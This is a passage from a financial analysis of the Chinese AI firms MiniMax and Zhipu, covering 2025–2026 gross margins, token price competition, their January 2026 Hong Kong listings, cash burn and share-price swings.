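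These designs could well have supported a high margin in 2025. DeepSeek's figures for February of that year imply a gross margin of about 69% at V3's regular prices, before counting free use and discounts, and MiniMax's prices were similar. But efficient design can't fully explain the enterprise margin, which was already 75.1% in 2023, before MiniMax released its first large mixture-of-experts model in January 2024 and Text-01 a year later. Most enterprise revenue in 2023 came from a few large customers, some of whom were probably buying licences or custom work.

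Licences, custom contracts and accounting probably explain more of the gap than model design does. If so, the 69.4% figure was not a good guide to what MiniMax would earn from selling large volumes of text tokens, which it began doing in 2026.

### The fall in gross margin in 2026

MiniMax's revenue from the enterprise line was $73.9 million in the first half of 2026, or 63.4% of its total revenue. This was more than four times the enterprise revenue of the second half of 2025. In its interim results, MiniMax attributes the growth to more paying customers, more API calls and the rapid adoption of its Token Plan, a subscription that includes an allowance of tokens.

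The company's overall gross margin was 17.9%, up from 12.1% a year earlier but well below the 33.7% of the second half of 2025. The 33.7% figure comes from subtracting the first-half results from the full-year results in MiniMax's annual report. The same method gives separate figures for the third and fourth quarters of 2025, using the nine-month figures in the prospectus and the annual enterprise revenue that MiniMax announced with its 2025 results.

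| Period | Enterprise revenue ($ million) | Share of total revenue | Company gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 9.2 | 30% | 12.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 6.2 | 27% | 38.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10.5 | 41% | 29.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 73.9 | 63% | 17.9% |

MiniMax's overall margin fell from the third quarter of 2025 onward, even as the enterprise share of revenue rose. If enterprise sales had kept a margin of 69.4% and apps a margin of 4.7%, the change in mix would have lifted the overall margin to about 46% in the first half of 2026. The margin on at least one of the two lines must therefore have dropped sharply. At Zhipu, by contrast, the shift toward cloud sales explains most of the decline in the company's margin.

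The enterprise line's margin almost certainly fell in the first half of 2026. MiniMax did not publish margins by line for that period, but a range can be calculated from its total gross profit of $20.8 million. For the enterprise line to have kept a 69.4% margin, the apps would have had to cost $73 million to run in those six months, twice what they cost in the first nine months of 2025.

| If the apps' gross margin was | The enterprise line's was |
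|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 4.7%, as in the first nine months of 2025 | 25% |
| 27%, a rough estimate for the third quarter of 2025 | 13% |

Zhipu's cloud margin for the same six months was 24.6%. Any advantage MiniMax had in 2025 seems to have mostly disappeared once both companies were selling tokens on a large scale.

MiniMax hasn't explained why its margin fell from the previous half-year. In its interim results, it compares the margin only with a year earlier and attributes the improvement to more efficient infrastructure. According to its accounts, revenue rose by $68.0 million and direct costs by $63.5 million between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so MiniMax kept only about 7 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after direct costs.

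The margin most likely fell because the growth came from low-priced text tokens, while licences, speech and custom contracts became a much smaller part of the business. The timing is consistent with this, as the margin began to fall in the last quarter of 2025, when MiniMax launched M2 at a low price and let developers use its API free for a limited time.

The Token Plan may have contributed, since a flat fee can lose money on heavy users, as with Zhipu's Coding Plan. But it was probably too small to explain most of the decline. MiniMax recognises subscription revenue over time, and it recognised $34.1 million this way in the first half of 2026. If app subscriptions brought in the same share of app revenue as in 2025, they would account for about $25 million of that. This would leave about $9 million for the Token Plan, or about an eighth of enterprise revenue. The estimate is too low if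 MiniMax records Token Plan revenue as customers use their tokens, as it does with ordinary API calls.

Computing costs are another possibility. A company whose sales are growing this quickly often has to pay for computing capacity before it has enough customers to use it. MiniMax's prepayments, other receivables and other assets rose from $17 million to $266 million in six months, and some of that increase may be advance payments for computing. It had also started to buy equipment, but depreciation was only $2.3 million, so its own machines can't have had much effect on the margin yet.

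Chinese customers became much more important to MiniMax over the same period. Revenue from mainland China rose by $37.2 million from a year earlier, while app revenue worldwide rose by $21.4 million. Unless app revenue abroad fell, at least $15.8 million of the increase in China must have come from enterprise customers, twice what MiniMax earned from them in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax was now growing quickly in China, the market it had supposedly gone abroad to avoid, but at a much lower margin.

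### Prices and sales since June

MiniMax raised its prices substantially when it released M3 at the start of June 2026, according to a headline listed with Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). MiniMax's launch page describes M3 as a model for coding and agents that can process up to a million tokens at once, using a new attention design. Two weeks after the release, Yicai's *腾讯云：下调MiniMax-M3与Hy-MT2-Pro模型价格* (2026) reported that Tencent's cloud business was cutting its M3 prices, including those for input, output and cached input. Tencent may have been passing on a cut by MiniMax or reducing its own margin to win customers.

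Sales kept growing after the increase. Beijing Business Today reported from the August results call that total revenue was 81.8% higher in the second quarter than in the first, which works out at about $75 million. Annualised revenue passed $800 million in August. MiniMax calculates this figure by multiplying one week's revenue by 52, so it took in about $15 million that week, compared with a weekly average of $5.8 million in the second quarter. Zhipu's annualised revenue was just over $2 billion on the same basis. MiniMax kept its year-end target at $1 billion, which suggests managers expected growth to slow.

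MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said on the same call that token use in July was 20 times January's. Enterprise revenue probably grew less. If app revenue was the same in both quarters and stayed at that level in August, enterprise revenue was about $60 million a month by then. January's figure was probably between $3.5 million, the monthly average for the previous quarter, and $6.7 million, the first-quarter average. On these estimates, enterprise revenue grew to about 9 to 17 times its January level, and revenue per token fell by roughly 15% to 55%, despite M3's higher price. Subscriptions, cached input and free use could have lowered the average.

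Low prices were still the main attraction for many customers. Reuters linked MiniMax's growth in the first half to demand for cheaper Chinese alternatives to American models. In 虎嗅's view, M3 was still well behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3, so MiniMax had less room to charge more. TMTPost reported users' complaints of a "disguised price rise" and warned that MiniMax could lose them to competitors.

On 19 October MiniMax went back to cutting prices with a new text model, M3.1 Flash. Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026) reported that the model's API price is lower than M3's and that, according to MiniMax, the overall cost of using it is 70% lower. Some of that saving could come from using fewer tokens. For example, a model that costs half as much per token and needs 40% fewer tokens for the same task would save the customer 70%. The release came about six weeks after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash,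 and Caixin described it as a bid for customers who want good value. MiniMax's shares rose on the news but then dropped to HK$168.3 during trading, their lowest price since the listing.

MiniMax also cut its subscription prices, at least temporarily. For the Singles' Day shopping festival on 11 November, it sold all its monthly token plans at half price on Tmall, according to 中国基金报's *最低三折卖Token！大模型厂商，首次卷向“双11”* (2026). Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen offered similar discounts. The newspaper saw the sale as a cheap way to reach small teams and office workers who would never visit a developer website. Such customers may use few tokens and so earn MiniMax a good margin, but they can leave when the discount ends.

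## What the two companies showed investors in January 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax sold their shares at almost the same valuation, but MiniMax's shares rose far more on the first day.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January | 9 January |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Money raised, before expenses | HK$4.3 billion ($552 million) | about HK$4.2 billion ($540 million) |
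| Company's value at the offer price | about HK$51 billion | HK$50.4 billion |
| Price at the end of the first day | HK$130.60, up 12.4% | HK$345, up 109% |
| Company's value at that price | HK$57.5 billion ($7.4 billion) | about HK$105 billion ($13.5 billion) |

The Zhipu figures are taken or derived from *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026). MiniMax priced its shares at the top of the range reported in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025). Liao gives HK$50.4 billion as the value of the offering, but this must be the value of the whole company, because the 25.4 million shares on offer were worth only HK$4.2 billion.

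The two companies also had almost the same revenue. Zhipu earned RMB458 million ($64 million) in the year to June 2025, and MiniMax earned $64.5 million in the year to September. Investors paid about 100 times annual revenue for each company at the offer prices, so they favored neither contracts with state bodies nor consumer apps.

About two-thirds of the money each company raised came from cornerstone investors, who agree before the public sale to buy a fixed amount and hold it for at least six months. MiniMax had 14 cornerstone investors, including Alibaba. Public investors in Hong Kong applied for more than 1,100 times as many Zhipu shares as were available to them.

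Both companies planned to spend most of the money from their listings on research. Zhipu allocated about 70% to developing its models and 10% to its platform, with the rest going to partnerships, investments and general expenses. MiniMax allocated about 90% to developing models and apps over five years.

### Listing without profits

A company that lists in Hong Kong normally has to pass one of three financial tests. The first requires profits, and the other two require at least HK$500 million of revenue in the latest financial year. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was about HK$340 million and MiniMax's was about HK$238 million, and both companies were losing money.

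Chapter 18C, which the exchange introduced in 2023, lets companies in fields such as AI and advanced chips list without passing those tests. A company with at least HK$250 million of annual revenue counts as a "Commercial Company". One with less is a "Pre-Commercial Company", which must have a higher valuation and show how it expects to reach that revenue. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was above HK$250 million, but MiniMax's was about HK$12 million below it.

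MiniMax therefore listed as a Pre-Commercial Company, although it already had revenue of about HK$416 million in the first nine months of 2025. The main effect was that its founders and largest early investors had to wait longer before selling their shares. MiniMax expected its 2025 accounts to meet the revenue requirement, after which it could ask the exchange to remove the label and shorten the wait.

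### How the companies described themselves

Installations on customers' computers brought in 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025, although the company presented its model platform as its business model. It planned to raise the API's share to half. To do that without shrinking the installation business, it had to increase cloud revenue more than fivefold. Zhipu passed the 50% target within months of listing, with cloud sales making up 86.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

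MiniMax called itself a "global AI foundation model company" (a foundation model is a general model that can serve many different products). But apps brought in 71% of its revenue, and someone who saw only the revenue table might have thought it was an entertainment and video company.

These descriptions fit the companies' spending much better than their revenue. Zhipu spent 8.4 times its revenue on research in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent 3.4 times its revenue in the first nine months. Both companies disclosed where their money came from, but they wanted investors to value them for their models.

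The two companies also ranked themselves in different markets. Zhipu said it was the second-largest developer of general-purpose models in China, with a 6.6% share in 2024. MiniMax said it was the tenth-largest foundation model company in the world, with 0.3% of a $10.7 billion market. Zhipu's 2024 revenue of about $43 million would have been 0.4% of that market, so it was larger than MiniMax on either measure.

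The forecasts in the two prospectuses made these small shares look more promising. Zhipu's consultants expected the Chinese market to grow from RMB5.3 billion in 2024 to RMB101.1 billion in 2030, or about 63% a year. MiniMax cited a forecast that the global market would grow 81% a year to reach $206.5 billion by 2029. If these forecasts were right, a company could keep the same small share and still grow at those rates. But the forecasts are for revenue, so they already assume that growth in use will far outweigh any further fall in prices.

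### What they told investors about price competition

Neither company named falling API prices among its main risks, of which Zhipu listed 12 and MiniMax five. Both warned that they might fail to keep up with competitors. The only price risk Zhipu listed was that the computing it buys could become more expensive. Both lists were selected from longer chapters on risk, so the omission doesn't mean that the companies ignored price cuts, and Zhipu acknowledged elsewhere that its cloud prices had fallen with the market. But neither company seems to have considered the price war one of its greatest dangers.

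MiniMax listed "enhancing the affordability of our AI technologies" among five ways to improve its cash flow. Lower prices could do this if the model also costs less to run and attracts enough new customers, but this is much less likely if competitors cut their prices at the same time and customers have no reason to switch.

Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, expected the price war to spread abroad, where he saw Zhipu's low price as an advantage. OpenAI's price cut in the summer of 2026 fits his prediction, although the most capable American models remained expensive.

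US policy could also limit the companies' access to technology or money. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts sales of certain American technology to it. Zhipu told investors that this had not materially affected its business. MiniMax warned that Americans who bought its shares in the offering would probably have to notify the US Treasury under a rule on investment in Chinese AI.

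### Whether low prices caused the losses

Zhipu lost RMB2,358 million ($327 million) in the first half of 2025. It spent RMB1,594.7 million on research and had revenue of RMB190.9 million. Even if serving customers had cost nothing, revenue would have covered only 12% of the research spending.

Each company's earlier margins can be used to estimate how much of its loss came from low API prices. If Zhipu's cloud segment had kept its 2022 gross margin of 76.1%, it would have earned about RMB22 million more on the same RMB29.1 million of revenue, equal to 1.4% of the company's research spending. MiniMax's enterprise margin fell less, from 75.1% in 2023 to 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. At the earlier margin, it would have earned about $0.9 million more, equal to 0.5% of its research spending.

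This calculation has a serious limit because low prices also reduce revenue. The table therefore adds two cases with higher prices but the same customer usage and direct costs.

| Assumption | Zhipu's extra gross profit, first half of 2025 | MiniMax's extra gross profit, first nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier margin, same revenue | RMB22 million (1.4% of research) | $0.9 million (0.5%) |
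| Prices three times as high | RMB58 million (3.6%) | $31 million (17%) |
| Prices 12.5 times as high, which reverses a 92% fall | RMB335 million (21%) | $177 million (98%) |

Zhipu would have made a large loss in every case. MiniMax's result depends much more on the assumption, because it spent less on research and had more enterprise revenue. In the last row, the extra profit would almost have paid for its research.

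That row is unrealistic. It assumes a price for MiniMax's M2 model of $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. MiniMax was selling M2 largely on its price, so most of its customers would have bought less or gone elsewhere. The enterprise line also includes sales that DeepSeek's price cuts did not directly affect, such as speech and video. Even the middle row is too high, since customers would probably have used less at three times the price.

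The price war could also have raised costs by forcing the companies to develop better models sooner. Research spending rose quickly in 2024, but at Zhipu the increase began too early for the price war to explain all of it. Zhipu spent RMB859 million on research in the first half of 2024, 62% more than in all of 2023, and DeepSeek didn't cut its price until May. Low API prices made the losses somewhat larger, but Zhipu and MiniMax would have lost a great deal of money even without them.

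### Paper losses and cash

The reported losses overstate what the companies were spending. Before listing, investors held shares that let them demand their money back in certain circumstances. The companies recorded these shares as debts. When MiniMax became more valuable, the recorded debt rose, and the increase counted as a loss even though no cash left the company.

More than 60% of MiniMax's reported loss comes from this accounting. Zhipu used a different method to value its investors' rights, and those rights made up a smaller part of its loss. The adjusted figures below also leave out share awards to staff and the cost of listing. Zhipu's figures are converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

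| | Zhipu, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported loss | RMB2,358 million ($327 million) | $512.0 million |
| Change in the value of investors' shares | RMB429 million ($60 million) | $313.5 million |
| Adjusted loss | RMB1,752 million ($243 million) | $186.3 million |
| Average cash use per month | RMB327 million ($45 million) | $23.5 million |

China Innovation Watch's headline that the two companies "burn $10 for every $1 in revenue" is right only for Zhipu, which used RMB10.30 of cash for every yuan of revenue in these six months. The ratio was unusually high because customers accept most of Zhipu's installations later in the year. MiniMax used about $4 of cash for every dollar of revenue. Its reported loss was close to $10 per dollar of revenue, but most of that loss came from the change in the value of investors' shares.

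Neither company was about to run out of money. Zhipu had RMB8.9 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of October 2025, enough for 27 months at the rate in the table. MiniMax had $1,046 million at the end of September, enough for about 37 months at the average of $27.9 million a month it expected to use over 2025.

But both companies kept spending faster. Zhipu's monthly cash use had tripled since 2023. MiniMax's forecast for 2025 implies that it would use about $41 million a month in the last quarter, up from $23.5 million before. At that rate its money would last only about 25 months, and less if it trained larger models. Zhipu had already raised more than RMB8.3 billion in eight private rounds, and a public listing let it seek more from a much larger group of investors.

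The listings raised enough to cover about a year of Zhipu's cash use and nearly two years of MiniMax's, at the rates in the table. Listing also ended earlier investors' special rights and converted their shares into ordinary ones. For MiniMax, this removed $2.3 billion of recorded debt and left it with more assets than liabilities.

Zhipu's losses continued to grow. According to *智谱市值破万亿港元 国产大模型获稀缺性溢价* (聂, 2026), it lost RMB4.7 billion in 2025 and spent RMB3.18 billion on research, 4.4 times its revenue. JPMorgan expected Zhipu to make its first profit in 2029.

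### How investors' judgement changed

After the first day of trading, MiniMax was worth about 1.8 times as much as Zhipu. Investors may have preferred MiniMax's foreign revenue and consumer apps to Zhipu's slow installation projects, though first-day prices also depend on how many shares are available.

By 22 June 2026 Zhipu was worth HK$1.07 trillion ($137 billion), almost 19 times its value at the end of its first trading day. Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that the rise came after the release of GLM-5.2, which ranked second in the world on a test of building web pages. Zhipu had also joined a major Hong Kong technology index that month, and its shares had become available to investors in mainland China. 聂 adds that new US export controls on Anthropic had led some foreign developers to try Chinese models.

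At that price, investors were paying about 260 times the RMB3.54 billion in revenue that the brokerage China Merchants Securities expected for 2026, compared with 100 times past revenue in January. Growth alone can't explain a higher price relative to expected revenue, so investors had either become more confident about later years or were competing for very few shares.

Before July, only about 17.4 million of Zhipu's shares, fewer than 4%, were free to trade. UBS analysts attributed Zhipu's high share price partly to this shortage and partly to the lack of other listed model developers. On 8 July another 25.7 million shares became available, which made the tradable supply about two and a half times as large. Cornerstone investors had bought the same number of shares in January, and at June's price their shares were worth about 20 times what they had paid.

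Investors sold before that date. On 2 July, Zhipu's shares fell by almost 15% during trading and its market value dropped below HK$800 billion, according to 第一财经's *智谱总市值跌破8000亿港元* (2026). The lock-ups on some MiniMax shares were also ending. In *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, Chan (2026) valued the shares due to reach the market at $11.5 billion.

Even so, Zhipu was worth 4.6 times as much as MiniMax by late August. Its annualised revenue was about two and a half times MiniMax's, so investors were paying nearly twice as much for each dollar of revenue. JPMorgan had pointed to Zhipu's ability to double its API prices while selling more. The bank argued that the quality of a company's models would increasingly determine what it could charge, and that its range of products and number of users would matter less. This view favoured Zhipu, which had expensive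 coding models, over MiniMax, which had many apps and a cheaper API.

Both companies' shares then fell sharply in the autumn as investors turned against AI companies. At the start of December, MiniMax's shares traded at about HK$111, a third below the offer price. They recovered when MiniMax released its M4 model on 3 December. 马 (2026) reported in *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* that they rose more than 19% that day. The next day they were up more than 40% at one point and closed up more than 17%, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026).

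每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) gives the price of MiniMax's M4 abroad as $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, about 2.6 times M2's launch price. It also reports that M4 runs on Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba, which could make it easier for MiniMax to find enough computing power for new customers.

MiniMax closed at about HK$155 on 4 December, judging by the next trading day's rise reported in 第一财经's *MINIMAX-W涨超8%* (2026). That was 6% below the offer price and less than half its first-day closing price. The company was worth about HK$55 billion, based on the number of shares implied by 伊's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (2026). This was slightly more than its value at the offer price, because it had about 15% more shares than in January. Zhipu's shares rose only about 5% over the two days after M4's release, so the ratio between the two companies' values fell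 by about a quarter.
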